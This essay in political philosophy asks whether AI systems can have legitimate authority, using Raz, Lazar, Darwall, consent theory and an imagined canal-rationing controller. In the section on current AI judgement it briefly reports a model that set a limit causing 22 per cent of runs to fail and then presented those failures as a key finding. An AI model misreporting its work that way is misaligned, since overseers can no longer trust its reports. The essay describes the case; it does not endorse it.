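# Whether AI systems can have legitimate authority over people and their collective decisions

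## What authority is, and how a computer system can restrain people

The legitimate authority of AI systems is a topic in political philosophy and law about whether a computer system, or a person or organisation that rules through one, can have the right to direct and restrain people. It also covers whether anyone may impose such a system on people who could cooperate without it. Governments already use software to allocate housing, healthcare and visas. Judges consult it on bail and parole, and employers monitor staff with it. Most of the philosophy the topic draws on, though, is about what gives a government the right to tell its citizens what to do.

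An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people. It need not use machine learning. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar observes that a simple regression often raises the same ethical and political issues as a deep neural network.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

Power is roughly the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires, as Lazar puts it in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). A bank has power over a driver if it can disable a leased car remotely after a missed payment. It has this power whether or not the driver thinks the lease is fair.

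Authority is the right to give directives that others have a duty to follow, and a directive is an instruction that a person can obey or disobey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the example of a highway speed limit of 55 miles per hour. If the legislature has authority, enacting the limit gives drivers a duty to keep to it, where before they had only their own judgement of what was safe. The duty comes from who issued the directive, so it would hold for a limit of 50 or 60 as well, even if 55 isn't the best number. Philosophers call this kind of reason to obey content-independent.

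Legitimacy is the moral right to rule or to enforce rules. A police officer who fines a speeding driver normally has this right. A resident who bought a radar gun and collected the same fines would lack it, even if every reading was accurate and the money went to road repairs. Philosophers disagree about how closely legitimacy is tied to authority. Some hold that a state can be justified in making and enforcing rules even if nobody has a duty to obey them. Others hold that a state has a right to rule only if people have a duty to obey it. The disagreement matters for machines because a machine might rightfully be used to enforce a rule even if nobody has a duty to treat its output as a command.

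All of this differs from perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a ruler or a decision is rightful. Someone who pays a telephone fraudster posing as a tax inspector believes the demand is rightful, but the fraudster has no right to the money. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean only the belief, which he traced to tradition, the charisma of rulers and trust in legality. Many social scientists still use the word that way. People can also fail to see that a ruler or a decision is rightful. The legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026) points out in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the public may not know how well or badly its government performs.

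The political theorist David Beetham did not accept so clean a separation. He held that a power relationship is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). Even on this view, a favourable opinion poll would not establish legitimacy, because people can approve of a ruler who fails by their own standards, for instance when they have been misinformed.

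### Lazar's three tests

Lazar focuses mainly on governing power, which is used to settle, implement and enforce the norms of an institution or community. Its ends must be justified (Lazar's "what" standard), its procedures must be legitimate ("how"), and the people who use it must have the authority to do so ("who").

Good ends alone are not enough. Suppose A governs B, C and D well. If nothing obliges A to continue, the other three are still at risk of interference that A could not justify. Procedures reduce this risk. Lazar's list, which borrows from the rule of law, includes treating like cases alike, giving reasons that the people affected can understand, letting them contest a decision, and removing decision-makers who persistently misbehave. Such rules also make the relationship less one-sided by giving B, C and D some power over A.

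A could satisfy all of that and still have appointed itself. Lazar's example is the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Its procedures seem impeccable to Lazar and its rulings often reasonable, but he thinks it lacks authority to govern because its position derives from the company's unilateral decision to create it. The smartphone contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic raised a similar problem. Google and Apple adopted a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into health departments' manual tracing. That may have been the right balance, but Lazar finds it implausible that two companies, rather than the health authorities of democratic countries, had the authority to choose it.

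Some philosophers think that power which passes the tests of ends and procedures passes the test of authority by default. Joseph Raz's theory also ties authority closely to performance. It holds that an authority is normally justified if people act better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Lazar replies that benevolent authoritarianism with good procedures is still authoritarian. Lazar bases this reply on two values, that people should stand as equals and that a community should shape its own shared life, and concludes that authority has to come from the governed community through democratic procedures. A reader who gives those values little weight will not be troubled by the Oversight Board. Lazar accepts that in a rare emergency unaccountable power may be the only way to prevent something worse.

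Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for procedures and says that most political philosophers would use it for the right to govern. Legitimacy in Lazar's sense is therefore only one part of legitimacy as the moral right to rule.

### Four roles for an AI system

"Rule by AI" can mean several arrangements, and the question of who exercises authority has a different answer in each.

**Advising an official.** A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, while a legislature's speed limit gives drivers a reason to do something. Philosophers call the doctor a theoretical authority and the legislature a practical one. A program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend resembles the doctor, and the judge who reads the estimate keeps the authority to grant or refuse bail, as long as the judge does not simply defer to the program. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the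 European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on credit scores from SCHUFA, a German company that banks consult before lending. The court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that a score counts as an automated decision in so far as the banks give it a determining role in granting credit. SCHUFA does not itself refuse loans, but if banks routinely follow its score, whoever designed the score has acquired much of the power to refuse them, and it is hard to see what gave the designers a right to that power.

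**Deciding subject to human approval.** The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next step in a person's case. In a statement quoted in a decision notice from the data protection regulator, the ICO, the department says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff accept or reject them, and that there are no targets for either. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool and found that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. In August 2025 the group complained to the regulator, alleging in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review. Formally, the official keeps the authority to decide. The two accounts of the tool's design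 are compatible, but neither establishes how often officials form their own view. The extra work of rejecting a recommendation gives some reason to doubt that they do, though it doesn't by itself show that anyone accepts recommendations without considering them.

Engel notes that traffic lights replaced policemen at junctions long ago, but the authority over drivers belongs to the road agency that installed the lights. Lazar similarly treats any system that merely applies its owners' rules as a tool through which the owners exercise power. On Lazar's account, a system very likely exercises power itself if it can substantially affect people, could have acted otherwise, and is not under any other agent's effective control. Lazar counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases, without implying that they are conscious or morally responsible. These conditions do not establish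 authority, since a system that had escaped its operators would meet them especially well.

When a machine decides alone, somebody must be able to show where the right to decide came from. Australia has been working on this since a royal commission examined Robodebt, a scheme that used automation to pursue supposed welfare debts. The commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* took up that recommendation in a public consultation.

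**Making the rules.** Engel distinguishes applying rules from generating them, and expects that people will keep checking what a language model drafts. But a draft can reflect values that the legislature never chose. Engel and two colleagues gave four language models several versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves five. All four were more willing than human participants to divert a runaway trolley towards a single victim. Claude was very hesitant to push someone off a bridge or sacrifice a hospital patient who would otherwise survive, while the other three were mostly willing. When told which moral theory to follow, Gemini adapted readily, Mistral somewhat, and Llama hardly at all, while Claude resisted utilitarian instructions. Newer models may respond differently, but a legislature cannot assume that a model will draft neutrally.

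Legislators who understand a draft and vote for it keep the authority, but if they let the system issue binding rules without approving each one, the system is legislating. Lazar's question about who has the authority to govern then applies to the AI itself as well as to the people who handed over the power. This already happens in a modest form. Lazar describes Anthropic's first written "constitution" for Claude as a set of overlapping, conflicting and unranked principles, so the model had to work out what they required with little human input, and in doing so set some of the terms on which people could use it.

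### Ten farms and a canal

An imaginary case helps to keep these distinctions clear. Ten farms draw water from one canal, which in a dry summer carries less than they want. An AI controller could measure the flow, set a ration for each farm, and close a farm's valve once it has used its ration. The farmers, a regional water agency or the company that sells the controller might propose this system, and the engineering would be the same in each case.

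Small changes can alter the controller's role. It could suggest a schedule to the farmers' elected steward, or set the valves each morning after the steward approves. If it only applies a formula the farmers have agreed on, it makes each decision without further approval but follows their rule. A controller that also chooses the formula, for example by favouring orchards over hay because trees take years to replace, is making the rules.

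A restraint is any limit imposed on what a person may do or is able to do. A message telling the sixth farm to stop drawing water at noon is a directive, because the farmer can ignore it, save the seedlings and face a fine. A valve that shuts at noon is a technological restraint, a limit built into a device or system so that disobeying is impossible or very hard. The bank used another when it remotely disabled the car. Locks and walls also work this way, but software can adjust the limit by the hour and for each person.

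A shut valve issues no instruction, but Lazar holds that its operator still needs authority, for reasons concerning what it means to control which options exist. Whether or not Lazar is right, the operator's legitimacy is in question, because the operator is enforcing a ration and needs a right to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a duty not to interfere with enforcement is separable from a duty to obey, so a farmer with a crowbar still has to consider whether forcing the valve would be wrong.

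Whether the farms need an enforcer depends partly on what sort of problem they have. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a simple coordination problem. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out the philosopher David Lewis's model of such cases, in which two people choose between options A and B, and each receives a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Neither gains by choosing differently from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives David Hume's example of two men in a boat who fall into a common stroke without any explicit agreement. Coordination of this kind can fail because people lack information about one another's choices, and an announcement will often fix that.

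In a collective action problem, each person gains by not cooperating, but all lose if nobody cooperates. The problem can persist even when everyone knows exactly what the others are doing. Hume saw that group size also matters. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if either shirks. A thousand people will find the plan hard to arrange and harder to carry out, since each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* cites the passage as a clear early statement of the difficulty. Ten farms fall between these two cases, and we can't tell from the description so far which they resemble more.

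The canal may well pose both kinds of problem. Limiting how much water each farm takes looks like a collective action problem. Setting the order in which they take it is closer to a coordination problem, because all ten farmers may prefer any fixed rota to a scramble, though each would like the early slot. A published timetable might be enough to make the rota work. Closing valves is a far stronger measure, and its advocates would have to show that the farmers could not keep to their rations without it.

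### What each kind of evidence can establish

Philosophers argue directly about the right to rule, and their conclusions are usually conditional. If authority requires the consent of each person it binds, the controller needs the agreement of all ten people; if a community can authorise it by democratic vote, a majority may be enough. Philosophers can test those premises against cases and against one another, but they cannot establish by argument whether the controller rations water well.

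Given assumptions about what each farm gains and loses, game theory can show whether cooperation would hold without an enforcer, which helps determine whether the valves are necessary. But a standard model doesn't include the right to impose a penalty, so it gives the same result for a controller the farmers chose and one a vendor forced on them, provided the penalties are the same and the farmers care only about water.

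Experiments can vary what such a model leaves out. Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale had participants earn money at a tedious task and asked them to pay 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. Participants could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with a vote. The more influence a voting rule gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most of them expected, correctly, that other people would also vote for recipients they found acceptable, and Engel concludes that they wanted the vote as a way to steer the money rather than for the sake of participating. An experiment can thus show what makes people comply and help explain why, but people may comply even if the tax collector has no right to the tax.

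Surveys measure perceived legitimacy. They can show whether people would tolerate a controller and which features they object to, and a government that ignores the answers may find its system hard to run. Approval in a survey does not amount to consent, which some theories treat as the basis of authority, because a farmer who tells an interviewer that the controller sounds fair has not agreed to be bound by it.

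Court rulings establish who had the legal power to do what, and inquiries can establish how a system operated. Legal power can change when the moral question does not. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that scoring of this kind is prohibited in principle, and left a court in Wiesbaden to assess whether German law contained a valid exception. The same score, with the same effect on the same borrower, could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on the wording of a national statute.

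## Whether making better decisions gives an AI the right to rule

Suppose the canal controller rations water better than the ten farmers would, and all ten know it. Many people would see that as most of the case for putting it in charge. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential theory of this kind. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and concedes that his answer relies on very few ideas and may seem inadequate.

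On Raz's service conception of authority, an authority is legitimate when it helps the people it directs do what they already have reason to do. Raz meant this account for officials, courts and legislatures, but its central test concerns how people fare when they obey, so it is natural to apply it to an AI. Hershovitz (2003) explains in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz takes legitimacy to entail a duty to obey. If an AI passed the test, people would therefore have a duty to obey it, and its authority would go beyond permission to enforce its decisions.

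### The service conception

Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. For the farmers, these include keeping the crop alive and leaving the neighbours their share. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, stresses that for Raz, whether someone has a reason is a matter of fact, so a farmer who doesn't care about the neighbours still has a reason to leave them water. A controller that held water back for its vendor to sell downstream would violate the dependence thesis.

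Kirby reads the thesis as requiring an authority to try to weigh its subjects' reasons itself, which some machines may not do. A controller that simply maximised the valley's total harvest might often set the right rations, but it would not have weighed what the farmers owe one another.

The theory's central claim is the normal justification thesis, which holds that a party normally has authority over a person if that person would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the party's directives as binding than by acting on their own judgement. Raz says "normally" because he does not intend the thesis to cover every case.

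If an authority meets that test, its directives give people pre-emptive reasons, which replace a person's own weighing instead of being added to it. Hershovitz contrasts a request with an order. Someone who asks for help with the groceries expects the other person to weigh the request against everything else they have to do, but a mother who orders her son to wash the dishes doesn't mean him to weigh the order against a game of tennis. He may still think about tennis, as long as it doesn't determine what he does. Raz compares this to a court judgment, after which the parties can no longer rely on their original claims against each other.

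The independence condition limits this, because on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Kirby traces the condition to the value Raz places on autonomy, which includes people's power to shape their own lives through the projects and relationships they take on. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatables loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board, but a member for whom the choice was an important exercise of autonomy might not be bound. On the canal, a farmer probably loses nothing by letting the controller decide when a pump runs. But giving up hay to plant an orchard that the farmer's children will inherit is probably an important exercise of autonomy, so the controller's decision might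 not bind the farmer even if it would choose the more profitable crop.

### Seventy, seventy-eight and eighty-five

The numbers in this example are invented. Each farmer faces 100 choices in a season about whether to draw water on a given day, and each choice has one right answer once all the farmer's reasons are counted, including those that concern the neighbours. A farmer working alone gets 70 right, one who always obeys the controller gets 85, and one who obeys except when confident that the controller is wrong gets only 78.

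A breakdown of the 100 choices shows why. The farmer and the controller agree on 65, of which they get 60 right and 5 wrong. They disagree on the other 35, where the controller is right 25 times and the farmer 10. The farmer feels confident in 21 of these disagreements and is right in 7 of them. Overriding the controller all 21 times therefore gains 7 right answers and loses 14, which lowers the score from 85 to 78. The farmer's confidence is somewhat informative, since the farmer is right in only 3 of the 14 disagreements without it. But acting on it would raise the score only if the farmer were right in more than half of the confident disagreements.

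The practical argument for pre-emption is that if the farmer weighs the directive along with everything else, the farmer's own errors can affect the decision again. Hershovitz reports that Raz also argues from double counting. If the controller has already taken the sixth farm's thirsty seedlings into account, a farmer who weighs them against the directive counts them twice.

The argument is consistent with some disobedience. Suppose that in 4 of the 7 confident cases where the farmer was right, anyone could see that weeds had choked the controller's sensor. A farmer who obeyed except when the sensor was visibly choked would score 89. Raz can accept this exception, because in his view a clearly mistaken order might not exclude any reasons. The exception differs from a general policy of trusting one's own confidence because the farmer can spot a choked sensor without redoing the controller's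 calculation.

The figures don't prove that the directive replaces the farmer's reasons, though. A farmer who treated it as evidence, and gave it exactly the weight its record deserved, would obey on the same days. Some philosophers therefore hold that an order is just a weightier kind of request. Raz replies that weight and exclusion can vary independently, since some requests are very weighty and some orders exclude very few other reasons. He may be right about orders in general, but a score of 85 supports either description equally well.

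### Authority over some people, on some subjects

Since the test compares obedience with a particular person's own judgement, the same adviser can have authority over one person and not another. Hershovitz imagines a doctor, Eboo, who has medical authority over Andy, a patient who knows nothing about medicine. Another patient, Dave, is a doctor himself. Dave's mother, who dispenses folk remedies, has no such authority over him. Eboo might, even if Dave knows slightly more than Eboo, because Dave's judgement about his own illness may be biased.

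A retired hydrologist on the canal who would get 90 choices right without help has no reason of this kind to obey a controller that gets 85 right. The reason to obey also depends on the subject, since the controller may be good at judging when soil needs water but hopeless at judging which fields to sell.

If a rota works only when everybody keeps to it, even the hydrologist has as much reason to follow it as anyone, and the rota's author needs no special expertise. Under Raz's theory, the controller can therefore have authority over all ten farmers about the order in which they draw water, but over only the nine who aren't hydrologists about when a field is dry.

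A controller that makes better decisions on average may also lack authority over a particular farm. Suppose ten farms make 100 choices each, and the controller is right 85 per cent of the time, so it makes 150 errors. If nine farms have 10 errors each and the tenth has 60, the tenth farmer gets 40 choices right by obeying but would get 70 right alone. The normal justification thesis applies to each subject separately, so the other nine farmers' gains can't give the controller authority over the tenth. Any duty the tenth farmer has to support a scheme that benefits the neighbours is already counted, because the scoring includes what the farmers owe one another.

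A count of errors may mislead even when the errors are evenly spread. An hour without water matters little in a wet week but could ruin the year's crop when an orchard is in blossom. Anyone testing the controller would have to weight each error by the harm it does, and the farmers may disagree about the weights.

The thesis compares obedience with what a person would manage alone, but the farmers could meet each spring and set the rations together. If their meetings got 84 choices in 100 right (another invented number), the controller would beat each farmer alone by 15 points but the meeting by only one. An argument for imposing the controller on people who could cooperate has to rest on its one-point gain over the meeting.

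### From expert to boss

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "this person knows better" to "this person may rule" the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers, and that some people are better at finding them, but he denies that this gives those people authority over everyone else. He thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among the people subject to it, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

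This objection applies to some subjects more than others. If the controller has a public record of predicting soil moisture, it's hard to see how a farmer could reasonably deny that it is an expert on soil, but the farmer could quite reasonably deny that it is an expert on whether orchards deserve more water than hay. Someone who doesn't accept Estlund's requirement of general acceptability will need a different objection.

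Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* distinguishes two readings of the normal justification thesis. On the first, the thesis shows that an individual has good practical reasons to accept someone as an authority. On the second, it sets out when a state or legal system is morally legitimate. Himma argues that it is false on both readings. The controller's record is clearly relevant to the individual's question, since a farmer who wants a good harvest would be foolish to ignore it, but it is much less clear how one farmer's better harvest could give anyone else a right to rule the valley.

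Stephen Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the benefits of treating someone as an authority, which the thesis relies on, are "reasons of the wrong kind" for concluding that they are one. Similarly, a prize for believing that the canal is full would give a farmer a reason to want that belief, but it would be no evidence about the canal. Darwall agrees with Raz that real authority creates pre-emptive reasons, but on his account they arise because someone with authority can demand compliance and the person under it is accountable for complying.

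Darwall's best-known example is about saving for retirement, and *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) follows the debate it started. Darwall supposes that he would save better for retirement if he simply followed a financial expert's directions, and that he has no sufficient reason not to. The normal justification thesis then seems to give her authority over him. Yet he does not seem to have a duty to obey her. If he ignores her and buys a worse fund, he has been imprudent, but she has no standing to complain that he disobeyed.

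Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority, only authority about what to believe, but denied that this was a counterexample to the thesis. Once Darwall accepts her view that a certain fund is the best, he knows what she knows about it, so she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, and the thesis's condition is no longer met. McBride finds two principles behind this reply. The first is that an expert's instruction doesn't satisfy the thesis if giving it leaves both parties knowing the same thing about the matter. The second is that the subject must be able to know that the expert knew better beforehand. McBride doesn't say whether the reply succeeds.

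If the reply does succeed, it removes much of what the theory seemed to offer an AI. Suppose the controller tells the sixth farmer that the soil will stay wet until Thursday, and the farmer believes it. The farmer then waits because the soil is wet, and the controller has acted as a good adviser. Most of the controller's advantage in the invented example could come from sharing information like this, in which case the improvement from 70 to 85 gives it no right to issue orders. The reply also seems to reduce Eboo to an adviser, since a patient who believes the diagnosis and the advice is in much the same position as Darwall with the fund.

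In Raz's central cases of surviving authority, the instruction itself helps to settle what people should do. These cases include coordinating people and making a vague boundary precise, such as by turning "a fair share" into a number of cubic metres. The controller could do both, but so could a much simpler system, or the farmers' steward with a printed timetable. If an AI had authority for this reason, that authority would depend less on its intelligence than on everyone's readiness to follow the same instructions.

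### How a decision is reached

Hershovitz argues that the quality of the controller's decisions is too narrow a basis for political authority. Patients don't care whether their doctor reads the literature or asks a colleague, provided the treatment is right, but citizens do care how a government decides. Many object to decisions made in secret even when the decisions are good. They may think secrecy produces worse policy, but Hershovitz holds that it also disrespects people as participants in their own government.

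Hershovitz also doubts Raz's framing of the problem. Raz asks what could give some people a right to rule others, which assumes that rulers and subjects are different people. In an ideal democracy the citizens bind themselves, much as a football team does when its members decide which tournament to enter. Hershovitz accepts that this leaves a hard question about people on the losing side, and that real democracies fall short of the ideal. But if equal participation matters in itself, a controller would still deprive the farmers of something valuable even if it reached exactly the decisions their meeting would have reached.

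Raz can offer a partial answer. A procedure can count as evidence about results, for instance if it is known to reduce bias. Raz also says the thesis and the independence condition are not always sufficient for legitimacy, so other moral considerations may be needed. Raz has called the idea that democracy comes close to self-determination the "least persuasive argument for democracy".

Hershovitz's point fits badly under the independence condition, which protects matters that a person should decide alone. The farmers' complaint would be that they should have decided together, and no single farmer had a claim to settle the rota for all ten. If Raz responds by adding further moral considerations, any argument about government will depend heavily on those considerations and correspondingly less on the controller's accuracy.

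### Whether the farmers can know

Raz holds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. If they can't form reliable beliefs about whom to obey, obeying will improve their conduct only by luck. Raz requires only that people could find out through an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter. The farmers needn't all audit the software, but an audit would have to be able to show whether its authority is legitimate.

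Placani sees three difficulties. First, evidence that obedience improves results gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but Raz's account requires them to believe that it is. A farmer can obey the controller as a working policy without believing that it has any right to be obeyed. This is close to Darwall's complaint, though Placani reaches it by asking what subjects can know.

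The other two difficulties concern the comparison. A farmer may have no common scale for comparing the value of a better decision with the value of making it personally, in which case nobody can tell whether the independence condition is met. What reason requires may also be too vague for anyone to say whether obedience has improved matters. Placani presents these as problems for the theory, not as a refutation. They matter little for deciding when to run a pump, because the farmers can check the soil afterwards, but are much more serious for dividing water between orchards and hay, where later observation may not show who was right.

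Kirby asks whether people must believe that an authority meets Raz's conditions for it to have authority over them, and finds support in Raz's work for both answers. If they must, authority is compatible with relying on one's own judgement, because each person judges whom to follow. But then someone with false beliefs could escape a good authority by failing to recognise it. If they need not, a government with true beliefs about what is good could have authority over citizens who sincerely reject those beliefs. Kirby argues that Raz can't both let people rely on their own judgement and bind those who fail to recognise a good authority. The choice would matter a great deal for an AI whose judgement was superior but which most people had, from their own point of view, good reason to distrust.

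### How good current AI judgement is

The whole argument depends on the premise that people would act better by following an AI than by judging for themselves. Forecasting provides some of the best evidence for this premise. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

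Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. But ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI models with superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction), provides further evidence of AI's forecasting ability. Its operators concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that the best models probably now forecast as well as superforecasters.

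These comparisons are demanding, and Raz's test is easier to pass. The controller only has to do better than the farmer, who is unlikely to forecast as well as a professional. So a leading AI system probably already meets the premise for many people on factual questions about the near future. According to Raz's reply to Darwall, this mostly makes it an authority on what to believe.

The evidence is weaker for work that is harder to define. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, where 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The models did better on coding and data analysis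 than on tasks that were open-ended or involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. But Fable 5.1 made basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. This standard is also high because Epoch's employees are specialists, so a model that misses it could still do the work better than most of the people it might one day direct.

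Even a perfect score on such tests would leave much of Raz's premise unproven. Every question Metaculus scores has an outcome that settles it, and Epoch's graders know what they want from a chart. An AI could predict exactly how much fruit the tenth farm would lose if its valve closed at noon, but it would still have to judge whether the other nine farms' gain justifies the loss. To judge that well, it would have to weigh what the farmers owe one another, along with facts such as a promise between neighbours or a family's attachment to an old orchard, some of which the controller may not know. The four language models that Engel and colleagues tested on moral dilemmas disagreed about when one person may be sacrificed for five. They can't all have been right, and nobody could work out which was from their scores on forecasting or coding.

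The farmers could test how well the controller weighs reasons by recording cases in which they all agreed, after a full discussion, that a ration had been unfair, and then checking how often the controller had predicted the complaint. Agreement is an imperfect guide to what reason requires, but it is more relevant than a forecasting score. They would also have to repeat the test when the software changed. Epoch published its results for Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and was reporting on Fable 5.2 the next month, so a record that justified obeying the controller in spring might describe software that had been replaced by harvest.

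## Whether consent or a vote can authorise an AI

The ten farmers could give the controller a right to ration their water by consenting to it. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even when the operation is certain to succeed, and consent might likewise give an AI the authority that good decisions alone do not. When a group is too large or too divided for everyone to agree, it usually votes instead. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decision systems often mistake other qualities for legitimacy, and that philosophers' theories of state legitimacy fit these systems badly.

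### Acceptance, fairness and the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a relation between the people who make decisions through a system and the people those decisions affect. The first group includes both the firm that designs the software and the official who uses it.

People often mistake public acceptance for legitimacy. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. Stone and Mittelstadt think people are more likely to make this mistake about automated systems than about most institutions, because people stop questioning what they use every day, calculation looks objective, and companies keep their software secret. Both would still measure public beliefs, since disapproval can force an organisation to change.

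The other mistake is to confuse legitimacy with fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Stone and Mittelstadt adopt Lazar's three tests and argue that these qualities concern how power is used and for what ends, but not who may hold it. They imagine a person with an excellent investment record whose friend spends impulsively. The investor would manage the friend's money better, and do so carefully and kindly, but has no right to take it over. Darwall's retirement example was about whether the saver must obey the expert, while this one is about whether the expert may take charge, so it also counts against a controller that shuts valves without claiming anyone's obedience.

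Stone and Mittelstadt's criticism of *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), seems only partly fair. Barocas and colleagues do ask whether anyone should deploy a given system at all, which is a different question from whether it treats groups equally. But they also explain the need for legitimacy by saying that institutions can't function well unless people believe those institutions share society's values, which is a point about perceived legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that Wang and colleagues, whom they also criticise, called accuracy, efficiency and fairness necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy. That view isn't confused, and necessary conditions are useful for ruling systems out.

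Chung and Schiff (2025) still mix the belief that an authority is legitimate with its right to rule. In *AI and the Social Contract*, they first define "subjective legitimacy" as a citizen's belief that a system of authority is justified, then use the same term for whether authority is rightfully exercised and recognised.

Stone and Mittelstadt accept that good ends can justify the use of illegitimate power. South Africa's apartheid government had no right to rule, but it was right to enforce the law against murder. Similarly, a controller with no right to ration water might justifiably close a gate to stop one farm from flooding another.

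Not every automated system needs new authorisation. An employer who already has the right to hire may use software to do it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that AI creates no new need for legitimation, because governments either use it in systems that are already coercive or use it without making coercion more pervasive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the need arises whenever there is a change in the parties to a power relationship or in the kind of power. When American courts began to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt seem right about Northpointe. A change in the kind of power is harder to identify, though, and without a clearer test the two sides could disagree about whether any given software update needs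 new authorisation.

### What would count as consent

John Locke gave the classic account of authority by consent in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). He argued that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under political power without agreeing to it. Once people have agreed to join a political community, the majority decides, unless the members have expressly agreed to require more than a majority. Locke thought a community that needed everyone's agreement for each decision would dissolve almost at once, since illness and business keep people away from meetings and those who come will disagree. If all ten farmers formed an association on these terms, six of them could adopt the controller against the wishes of the other four. If only nine joined, the tenth would keep the liberty they had before, and the nine could ration only themselves.

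Most people have never signed any such agreement with their government. Locke argued that they consent tacitly by owning land in its territory, lodging there for a week or even travelling on its roads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts David Hume's objection that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. A farmer who keeps farming after a vendor has fitted valves along the canal is in much the same position as Hume's passenger.

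The farmers' consent can give the controller authority only if they know what they are agreeing to. Stone and Mittelstadt say this arguably includes what data the designers used, how the system fits into other arrangements and what results a person can expect. They doubt that everyone could ever understand enough. Their standard may be too strict, since patients validly consent to anaesthetics they couldn't explain. But the farmers would at least need to know what the controller is meant to achieve, how often it has been wrong and who can change its settings.

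People also need a reasonable alternative for their consent to be valid. Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways people can lack one. A defendant can't choose another court, every provider in an industry may use similar software, and a school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so they are more likely to be subject to systems that fail this test. On the canal, a farmer with a deep well can refuse the controller. If the water agency makes the others choose between the controller and no water, their signatures won't amount to valid consent.

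The third condition is a way to withdraw. Locke allowed this only to people who had consented tacitly, and they had to give up their land. Express consent bound a person for life unless the government collapsed or cast them out. Few people would accept such terms for software, which may change completely within a year. A farm could instead have the right to return to a hand-operated gate at the end of each season. But if one farm leaves and draws what it likes, the other nine can't rely on their rations. Individual consent is therefore a poor basis for the controller's authority, because the controller is only useful if it binds everyone on the canal.

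Someone who clicks "agree" on a social network's terms appears to give express consent, but has rarely read the terms, and the company can usually change them. A user who shares holiday photographs can easily close the account, but a trader whose customers are all on the platform would lose their livelihood by leaving. The same click can therefore be valid consent from one user but not another. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate systems whose decisions matter little. That is probably too restrictive, since two companies that choose an AI arbitrator for a large contract dispute could meet all three conditions.

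Continued use of an AI system doesn't establish consent to its authority. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) criticise the idea that companies endorse the European Union's rules by following them. Meta redesigned its data systems to comply with EU privacy law, under which it has been fined more than €2.5 billion. Its compliance shows that disobedience is expensive, and a trader's continued use of a platform may show only that leaving would be expensive.

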